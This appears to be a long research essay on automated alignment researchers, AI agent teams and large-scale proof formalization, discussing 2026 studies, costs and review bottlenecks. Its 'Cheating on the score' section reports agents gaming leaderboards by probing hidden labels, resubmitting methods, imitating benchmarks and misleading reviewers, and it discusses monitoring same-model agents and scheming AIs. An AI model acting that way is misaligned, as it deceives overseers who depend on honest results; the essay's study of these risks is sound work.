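An automated alignment researcher (AAR) plans a study as well as carrying it out, and decides after each result what to try next, whereas an agent that runs a parameter sweep or an audit carries out one step of a study somebody else has planned. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published two studies of AAR teams, in April and August 2026. In both, the agents worked on outcome-gradable problems, on which a computer can score every attempt, and could read the results of other agents in their team.

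### Learning from a weak teacher

The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, concerns weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples and gets many of them wrong. A stronger model learns from those labels, and the aim is to make it better than its teacher. In the main task, the models picked the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion.

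The researchers score a method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent. A student that reaches 65 percent has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

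Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had advantages in this comparison. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of their gain may come from fitting their methods to the test questions.

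One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them. A more elaborate method, with a PGR of 0.93, looks for a direction in the student's internal activity that separates better replies from worse ones, and gives more weight to labels that agree with it. The agents succeeded with many approaches that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

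### Nine agents with and without directions

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine received no directions and improved more slowly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, puts the second team's final result at almost three times the human score, which works out to a little below 0.69.

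The agents without directions soon settled on a few approaches, particularly self-training, in which the student learns from labels it has produced itself. Wen and colleagues call this idea convergence "entropy collapse". To measure it, they had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

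Here p is the share of agents working in a family. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in the same family, about 1 bit if five work in one family and four in another, and 3.2 bits if all nine work in different families. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions but not in the other team.

However, there was only one team of each kind. The published error bands for entropy come from resampling the agents within a team, so they cannot measure how much two teams with the same instructions would differ. Agents that read the same forum may all follow one lucky early result.

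Smaller trials during development suggest that the kind of direction agents receive matters. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, agents working from it did much worse than agents given vague directions. The ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded sensible failed in practice. A fixed workflow also slowed the agents down, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea in a smaller experiment. Agents made the best use of each other's findings when each had a local copy of all the findings, whereas with a search tool they found only what they already knew to look for.

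### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to new tasks, judging answers to mathematics problems and computer code. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on guesses the student made before training, which are much less accurate for code.

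Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two replies, and corrects the labels accordingly. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, because they let the model answer only with a single A or B.

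Wen and colleagues give the method that lost its effect in production a PGR of 0.78, well below the best, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning method and Anthropic calls it the most effective one. They report no production test of the method that worked on both mathematics and code. The failed test shows that success on small models does not guarantee success on a large one, but it leaves open whether the best method would have worked.

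### Ten known flaws

In the August study, Chen and colleagues ran teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, each team working on one flaw. The ten flaws included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, social bias and hallucination. For each flaw, the researchers chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

Four other agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. The five researchers then worked in rounds for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Results were posted to a shared forum and leaderboard after training and scoring. The teams produced 1,601 methods.

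Chen and colleagues define the safety headroom on a benchmark as the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For each benchmark, they calculate the share of this gap that a method closes. The method's overall score is the geometric mean of its shares on three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores 33 percent, and a method that fails to improve any one of the benchmarks scores zero.

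The best methods closed 26 percent of the headroom for sycophancy and up to 96 percent for other flaws. For every flaw, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and Petri audits found less of the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison.

The training made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost abilities did not reject these methods because it reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that the methods preserved general capability. The later version says that they largely preserved it, and its title limits the result to well-characterized failures.

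The agents also needed to be scored on several benchmarks. One team was scored on a single test of prompt injection, a flaw in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document. Its method closed 71 percent of the headroom on that test, but 2 percent and −12 percent on two other tests of the same flaw.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher leaderboard score did not always mean a safer model. For two flaws, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

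| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard made the models nearly as safe as the top-ranked ones did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that eight methods are too few to establish this pattern. If it holds, a larger team that mainly adds attempts could keep raising the top score without making the model much safer.

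### Thirty human proposals

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 training methods from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours per idea, and the proposals covered seven of the ten flaws. Chen's team implemented each proposal and trained a model with it three times. For all seven flaws, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

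The people never saw a result, so they could not correct a method that failed its first test. Each team of agents had about 150 methods scored, which gave each agent roughly thirty rounds to make such corrections. The agents' score is also the best of those 150, while people submitted about four ideas per flaw. If all the ideas came from the same normal distribution, the best of 150 would on average be 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four would be 1.0 above it, so the agents would lead by 1.6 standard deviations without having better ideas.

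For three of the seven flaws, no human idea both passed the check for lost abilities and scored above zero. For the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to outscore the best human idea.

In the deception results, the agents' lead over humans is much larger when comparing averages than when comparing best methods. Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the headroom over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 percent. But it reports that the agents' best method was only 20 percent ahead of the best human one. Both methods work mainly by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

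Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not treat the comparison between agents and human researchers as a direct contest. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the processors used for training.

They then tested whether human ideas make good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents received one human proposal in full, with instructions to implement it faithfully before changing it or moving on. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

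This suggests that the agents did not need a person to pick their direction, but they still depended on human work. All of them had read a survey of published human research. Before the agents began, people had also chosen the benchmarks and checked each one by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. People were still pivotal in coming up with benchmarks in *Aligning Autoresearch*.

### Why distinct directions helped in only one study

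Chen and colleagues also tried giving each agent in a team a different human idea. They tested this on jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request to get a model to comply. In seven teams of five agents, each agent started from a different human proposal. In another seven, all five agents started from the same proposal, and another seven teams had no human proposals. The teams without human proposals scored highest, although the differences were within the margin of error. In April, by contrast, the team with distinct directions had done much better.

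| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Distinct starting points | Vague directions | Complete human proposals |
| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |
| Variety of ideas | Lasted | Disappeared within about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Large gain | No gain |

The variety did not last in the jailbreak test. Chen and colleagues measured the entropy of method families over a moving window of eleven methods. Teams with five proposals began at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared proposal at 1.5, equivalent to about 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. In the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of a window in which ten of the eleven methods belong to one family. The varied start did not help, but because the variety faded, the test cannot show what lasting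 variety would have done.

The starting points also differed in how specific they were. In Wen and colleagues' development trials, specific ideas had already worked much less well than vague directions. An agent given a vague direction has room to find a good method within its own area, but an agent given a specific idea that does poorly has a reason to copy the leaders on the forum.

Convergence may also do little harm when the shared approach is a good one. The agents in the August study were given a literature survey, and for sycophancy 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But on two of the ten flaws, they switched to a different type of training once it did better. Across all ten, the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising.

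Agents confined to a poor approach did much worse. In one sycophancy run, they could use only ordinary supervised training, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. They tried more methods than any other sycophancy team in that comparison but closed only 4.5 percent of the headroom. When the researchers allowed one extra technique, which also keeps the student close to a frozen copy of the original model, the figure rose to 18.7 percent, and with no restriction it was 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. If the agents without directions in April also converged on a poor approach, that would explain why distinct directions helped.

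The April result could also be luck, since it comes from one team of each kind. Testing this would require running several teams on both problems under each condition (vague directions, specific ideas or no guidance) and keeping some teams from converging on similar ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tried to preserve variety by running two searches that accepted a proposal only if a model with web access judged it surprising enough. The resulting method for power seeking matched the earlier score and was much safer in Petri audits. The one for sycophancy scored higher on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits. Team structure may also affect variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups of agents playing researchers and found that senior experts in a hierarchy produced the least varied ideas. In groups of equals, senior characters produced more varied ideas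 than junior ones, so expertise alone did not cause the lack of variety.

Automated researchers that use different methods could still make the same mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that the outputs of AIs with the same weights and training may be more closely correlated than those of human researchers.

### The value of a shared forum

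Agents that share results can build on each other's work, but sharing also makes it easier for them to converge. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the best score among the first 150 methods fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent.

This is weak evidence, because each version ran only once. Another run, with a prepared literature survey but no internet access, scored 29.4 percent. Removing internet access thus appeared to raise the score by about as much as removing the forum appeared to lower it. Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same version differed by more than this, and they call the results suggestive.

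Experiments outside alignment have more runs to compare. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on tasks such as writing fast code for graphics chips and formalizing a mathematical proof. On 8 of 12 tasks, an average team of ten agents with a forum scored higher than the best of ten agents working alone. Results were more mixed in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), where communication made teams of four perform 13 percent better on one task and slightly worse on another.

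### Cheating on the score

Agents in both studies tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the April study, some noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. However, Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they fixed the test environment.

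The August study had stricter controls. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, could not read the hidden test data, and needed approval for their code. Afterwards, a monitor searched the record of each attempt and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

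The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on whether agents running the same model had cheated, and it could read their reasoning, where they often stated their plans openly. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases but warns that future models may be harder to monitor. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduces a benchmark, HackBench, on which current research agents were not good enough at locating such tricks.

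### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much more capable target. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. The early version had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods, and the score came from Petri audits covering all ten flaws.

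In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65 percent of the headroom with about 2,400 training examples, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

The two figures are close, but only on a narrow measure. Sonnet 5 optimized directly for these audits, while Anthropic's own training also has to address problems outside the ten flaws. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. Still, the result suggests that a model can fix known flaws in another model without being the more capable of the two. During a capability hold, existing models could do this kind of work on one another.

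### More agents or more time

Neither study measures the returns to parallel labour. Wen and colleagues used nine agents both with and without directions. Chen and colleagues used teams of five, eight and twelve in different parts of their study, but the problem, the target model or the computing power also changed. The results therefore do not show whether ten agents would have finished sooner than five.

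The agents' success also depended on many successive rounds of work. In April, nine agents shared 800 hours, about 89 hours each, so they could keep learning from earlier experiments. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But a single training run took up to two hours, so agents with a few hours each might complete only two or three full-length runs in sequence. They would have to replace most of the learning between rounds with a wider search, and neither study tested how well that works.

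Chen and colleagues' longest runs show that extra time can also stop helping. They had twelve agents work for a week on a 72-billion-parameter model, scoring ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. The agents found their best acceptable solution on the third day or early on the fourth, and none of their next 112 submissions, made over 80 hours, improved on it. All twelve submissions with higher scores were unacceptable because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. A similar team of agents working on a 32-billion-parameter model was still finding improvements on the last day.

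Outside alignment, Wang and colleagues varied the number of agents while keeping the model and the time per agent the same. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a single team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 and lower than ten separate teams of ten. *AIRA_2* (2026) compares one, two, four and eight agents over 72 hours.

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of either alignment study, although the code for both is public. *ReSI* (2026), published in October, extends the approach by having a system look for a model's weaknesses and devise training to fix them, with a fixed test for each update. It does not repeat the original comparisons.

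An AI company could afford to test the effect of team size directly. Running seven teams at each of four sizes (one, three, nine and 27 agents) would cost about $550,000, based on the April study's $22 per agent-hour and 89 hours per agent. If the teams of 27 took as long as the teams of nine to reach the same PGR, Trammell's ceiling on the number of useful researchers would be below 27 for this problem.

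## AI agents dividing hard problems outside alignment

Outside alignment, researchers have compared single agents with teams on a much wider range of tasks, including some that can hardly be divided. In autumn 2026, AI companies reported that large teams of agents had worked on very long or famously difficult mathematical proofs.

### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In the others, the agents debated, followed a coordinating agent's instructions, or did both. The study covered 260 combinations of setup, model and benchmark, with up to nine models on each of six benchmarks. The table shows each team's change in results relative to the single agent on five of the benchmarks.

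| Task | Single agent's success rate | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

A team of agents can divide the analysis of a company: one reads the regulatory news, another reads the company's filings and a third assesses the likely effects on its operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft task, the agent has to make an object from raw materials. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary.

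Extra agents made the results on the serial task worse, rather than just failing to help, because Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing power as the single agent. Each team member therefore had fewer steps to work with and spent some of them on messages. A company with spare chips could avoid this loss by leaving the serial task to one agent. The experiment shows which tasks divide well, but it didn't measure whether teams finish sooner.

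Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time, probably because there was less left to gain. The single agent did fairly well at planning, which makes that result harder to interpret. But single agents did about as well at fixing software and even better at office tasks, and teams lost far less on those, so the order of the steps seems to matter apart from how well a single agent does. The teams had at most four agents, and the models date from 2025.

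*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) used larger teams of agents to build web applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents, and the total number of tokens kept rising as the teams grew. Token counts don't measure time, so a team of twenty might use tokens inefficiently and still finish sooner than a smaller team.

How well a task divides can also depend on how it is set up. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The work was easy to divide while the agents had hundreds of small tests to pass, because each could take a different failing test. But compiling the Linux operating system was a single large test, and all the agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Because an established,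 correct compiler already existed, Carlini could use it for most of the Linux files and give the new compiler a random selection, so that different agents found different bugs.

### Teams that check less

Dividing a project can leave nobody checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team in which a manager split the same programming job among eight coders. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

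The agents had to choose between missing sepsis patients and overspending. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and sending one home costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, 28 of whom have sepsis. The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

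Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong on the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

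Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change anyone's code, worked better. On the sepsis task, this brought testing back to roughly the level of a single agent. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a document from the manager setting out the safety requirements. The document alone did not increase testing, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious.

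The study covers only Claude models and jobs with two incompatible goals, so teams doing research may not fail in the same way. If they do, reviewing each part of an alignment project separately will not be enough. Somebody also has to test the combined result, which can't be done until the parts exist.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups

A mathematical proof written in a formal language needs much less of this supervision because a computer can check how the parts fit together. Rewriting a proof in such a language, called formalization, is slow for people because the computer accepts no gaps, and published proofs leave out many steps that readers find obvious.

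Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalizing it to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized it in 11 days in the formal language Lean. According to Anthropic, they proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of code. One researcher occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

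The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Later attempts succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, explains that the platform arranges a project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent can look up which statements still need a proof, take one, and split it into smaller statements if it is too hard. Prove2Me is a good example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, because it let the same kind of agents do work they had failed to coordinate without it.

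The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About 100 mathematicians proved it over several decades, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which formalized the whole classification in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

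### Why formalization divides well

The human proof determined what the agents had to prove. The Fermat agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument from an existing survey, so the large theorems they would need were clear from the start. Axiom's agents began with a blueprint drawn from the literature. Cureton and colleagues have published that blueprint as a map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

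A complete plan also removes most of the waiting. When one theorem in a proof depends on another, an agent can assume the earlier theorem and prove the later one while a second agent works on the earlier one, as long as the earlier theorem has been stated. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's timeline of the project, reports that by the ninth day the agents had finished all sixteen steps of one part of the argument, although the result those steps depended on still had no proof. When an agent proved the last open statement on the eleventh evening, the platform marked the rest of the theorem as proved within seconds.

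If an agent assumes something false, the work built on it is wasted. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewer passed a false statement after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another reviewer found the mistake by calculating that case, before anyone had written a proof that relied on the statement.

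The computer then accepts or rejects each proof without a person reading it. Prove2Me checks statements one at a time, so Anthropic also recompiled all of them outside the platform and checked that they fitted together without circular reasoning. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams often left out this kind of final test. Lean statements also suit the way agents work together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble dealing with each other as long-term colleagues.

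The plan does not have to be perfect. Axiom's agents and staff had to depart significantly from the published proof in 34 places, though its overall structure was sound. The most serious departure was a different argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The project also produced a new result in group theory. *The Next Web*'s "The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it" quotes a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, who says the achievement reveals nothing new about mathematics but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

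Some serial work remains even here. A team at Tsinghua University has formalized four important theorems from the classification. According to a Chinese news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), the resulting network has 30,298 statements, and its longest chain has 458, each depending on the one before. If all the statements took equally long and each had to wait for those beneath it, unlimited workers could finish about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, running independent tasks at the same time made the project 4.2 times as fast. The system made changes one at a time whenever they could affect the whole network.

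### A thousand agents on the same theorem

In November, Anthropic repeated the Fermat project with 1,000 agents running a newer model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. They used an ordinary shared database instead of Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them.

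The agents also received a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project. Part of the planning was therefore already done, so this was not a clean test of team size.

According to the published figures, the first team wrote about 6 billion tokens in 11 days, or 23 million an hour. The second team needed only a third as many and wrote about 70 million an hour. The ninefold speedup therefore came from writing roughly three times as fast and needing a third as much text. The second team had more than ten times as many agents, so each agent wrote much less per hour than one in the first team. These agents may have spent time waiting for Lean to check their files or for the lead to assign work. The better model and the supplied material probably did more to shorten the proof than the number of agents did.

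When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that swarms of agents will make AI dramatically more capable. The Fermat projects are compatible with that view, because the thousand agents repeated something a much smaller team had already done. The projects are better evidence that a large team can save calendar time on a task that AI can already do.

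### Proofs that needed new ideas

AI has also solved problems that had no known proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens of open problems during these months.

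Such results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every conceptual advance takes decades no matter how the work is done. They do not show whether the work is serial, because an AI could solve an old problem quickly in at least three ways.

One way is to work through a long chain of ideas at high speed. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 16 million tokens in 88 hours, or roughly 12 million words. A mathematician writing 2,000 words a day would need about 16 years to write that much. If the proofs were found this way, the work was serial, and the model succeeded because it ran fast.

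Another possibility is that one of many attempts happened to start in the right place. In that case the problem was difficult because good starting points are rare, and running more copies of the model would help. A third possibility is that people had already done most of the serial work. A model can draw on decades of published techniques and failed attempts, and may only have to find a combination that nobody had tried. Tao's solution of the Erdős discrepancy problem similarly depended on a theorem from the same year.

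*Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The company ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. If all of the agents ran throughout, that is about 100 years of agent time in less than four days. The same total could describe 10,000 separate attempts or one project with 10,000 parts, which would have very different implications for how much a larger workforce helps. To tell these apart, one would need to know how many attempts failed, how long the successful one was, and what people contributed.

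A mathematician was involved in the Riemann proof, so it is also weaker evidence about what agents can do without direction. This matters less for a capability hold because people would still be available, though they would be few compared with the AI copies.

Which explanation is correct matters more for alignment. A frozen AI workforce would still have faster reasoning and more attempts, but it would not have a large stock of earlier human work to draw on, because alignment is a young field and its researchers often disagree about which earlier work is useful.

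### Problems that somebody has already stated

Everyone who worked on the Riemann hypothesis knew what a proof would have to show, so a correct proof counts as a success even if it uses unfamiliar ideas. Once a computer has checked the proof, nobody has to persuade a generation of sceptics, which is one of the delays in Soares's account of conceptual progress.

Soares's examples, Einstein and Grothendieck, did more than answer questions others had already stated. But an exact question can also lead to new concepts. André Weil stated a set of conjectures about equations in 1949, and Grothendieck rebuilt much of algebraic geometry partly to prove them. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974, 25 years after Weil stated the problem. If mathematicians find concepts in the AI proofs of 2026 that are useful for many other problems, these proofs will be direct evidence that AI can do such work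 faster. Finding out will take time, because people first have to understand the proofs and try the ideas elsewhere.

Alignment has no agreed statement of this kind. To prove that a model will never deceive its supervisors, researchers would first have to define deception in terms of the model's outputs or internal activity, say which situations the proof covers, and decide what it may assume about training. A computer could check that the proof follows from the definition, but not that the definition includes everything people would recognise as deception, such as a true statement that the model chose because it would mislead.

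The Fermat agents could make up thousands of intermediate statements without anyone approving them, because the theorem they had to prove was fixed. A badly chosen statement wasted some effort but could not change what they proved. In alignment, the goal itself is uncertain, and researchers disagree even about what form it should take. Some want a mathematical guarantee, while others would accept good behaviour under thorough testing.

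Some theoretical problems in alignment are exact enough for the comparison to hold, such as whether a given training procedure must find a certain kind of solution under stated assumptions. AI could now solve many of these in days. Most of the calendar time would then go into choosing assumptions that are true of real models.

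## Judging results and choosing what to study

When a computer can't check a piece of research, a person has to judge it. Few people can judge alignment research well, so their time can limit how much a large AI workforce achieves.

### A thousand reports a week

Suppose a company's AI agents write 1,000 alignment reports a week, one in ten has a serious error, and the people able to judge them can properly review only 20 a week. If the company uses only reviewed reports, it gets about 18 sound ones a week, and doubling the number of agents would not change that. If it also trusts the other 980, it accepts about 98 faulty reports a week without knowing which they are. If a later study relies on five unreviewed reports, the chance that all five are sound is 59 percent (0.9^5).

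Reviewing a random sample helps only a little. If reviewers find two bad reports among 20, the true share could be from about 1 to 32 percent, and they still don't know which unread reports are bad. They would do better to review the reports that matter most. In *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, an editor does this by matching the depth of review to a paper's scope. If 50 of the 1,000 reports matter for a decision, random review covers an average of one of them a week. Perfect selection covers 20, but somebody has to choose them before anyone has read them closely.

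Reviewing is parallelizable, since fifty times as many reviewers could cover all 1,000 reports. But there is a shortage of people with enough experience to review, much like the shortage of research leads that Kidd described.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, two researchers report that their agents produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes within weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month. One person would need more than seven months to review it all at three working days per item, which the researchers consider short for a careful check. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain, in which 46 percent of those who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

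Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 fast agents would write about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time readers could read. Most of that would be working notes that aren't needed to judge a finished report, though someone looking for hidden cheating might want them. Lermen also expects people to stop double-checking after the first few rounds of results hold up.

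*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of work stays above reviewers' capacity, and that the remedy is to limit incoming work. Machine learning shows signs of this: AI alone wrote an estimated 21 percent of the reviews submitted to one leading 2026 conference. During a capability hold, such a limit would mean leaving much of the AI workforce idle or giving it work that needs less review.

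### What experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improves. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what else it predicts. These questions are less clear-cut, but people can keep correcting their answers with experiments and mathematics, and fields such as biology and physics have a good record. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think and argue, and they often still disagree.

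By this definition, even general relativity, one of Soares's main examples of serial work, was not conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. In one example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways too. The conceptual part of the field includes identifying threats that nobody can test yet, defining terms such as "agency", and combining evidence into a case that a system is safe.

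Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using a great deal of it to find out when people can trust AI with conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones, to get evidence about how well it would do on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

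Copies could run thousands of these experiments at once, but the conceptual work that depends on the results has to wait. The plan therefore puts a parallel stage before one that may be serial. It also assumes AIs about as good as the best human alignment researchers. A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could behave well on every problem people can grade and badly on the rest. Carlsmith acknowledges this and considers detecting such AIs an especially important use of the empirical work.

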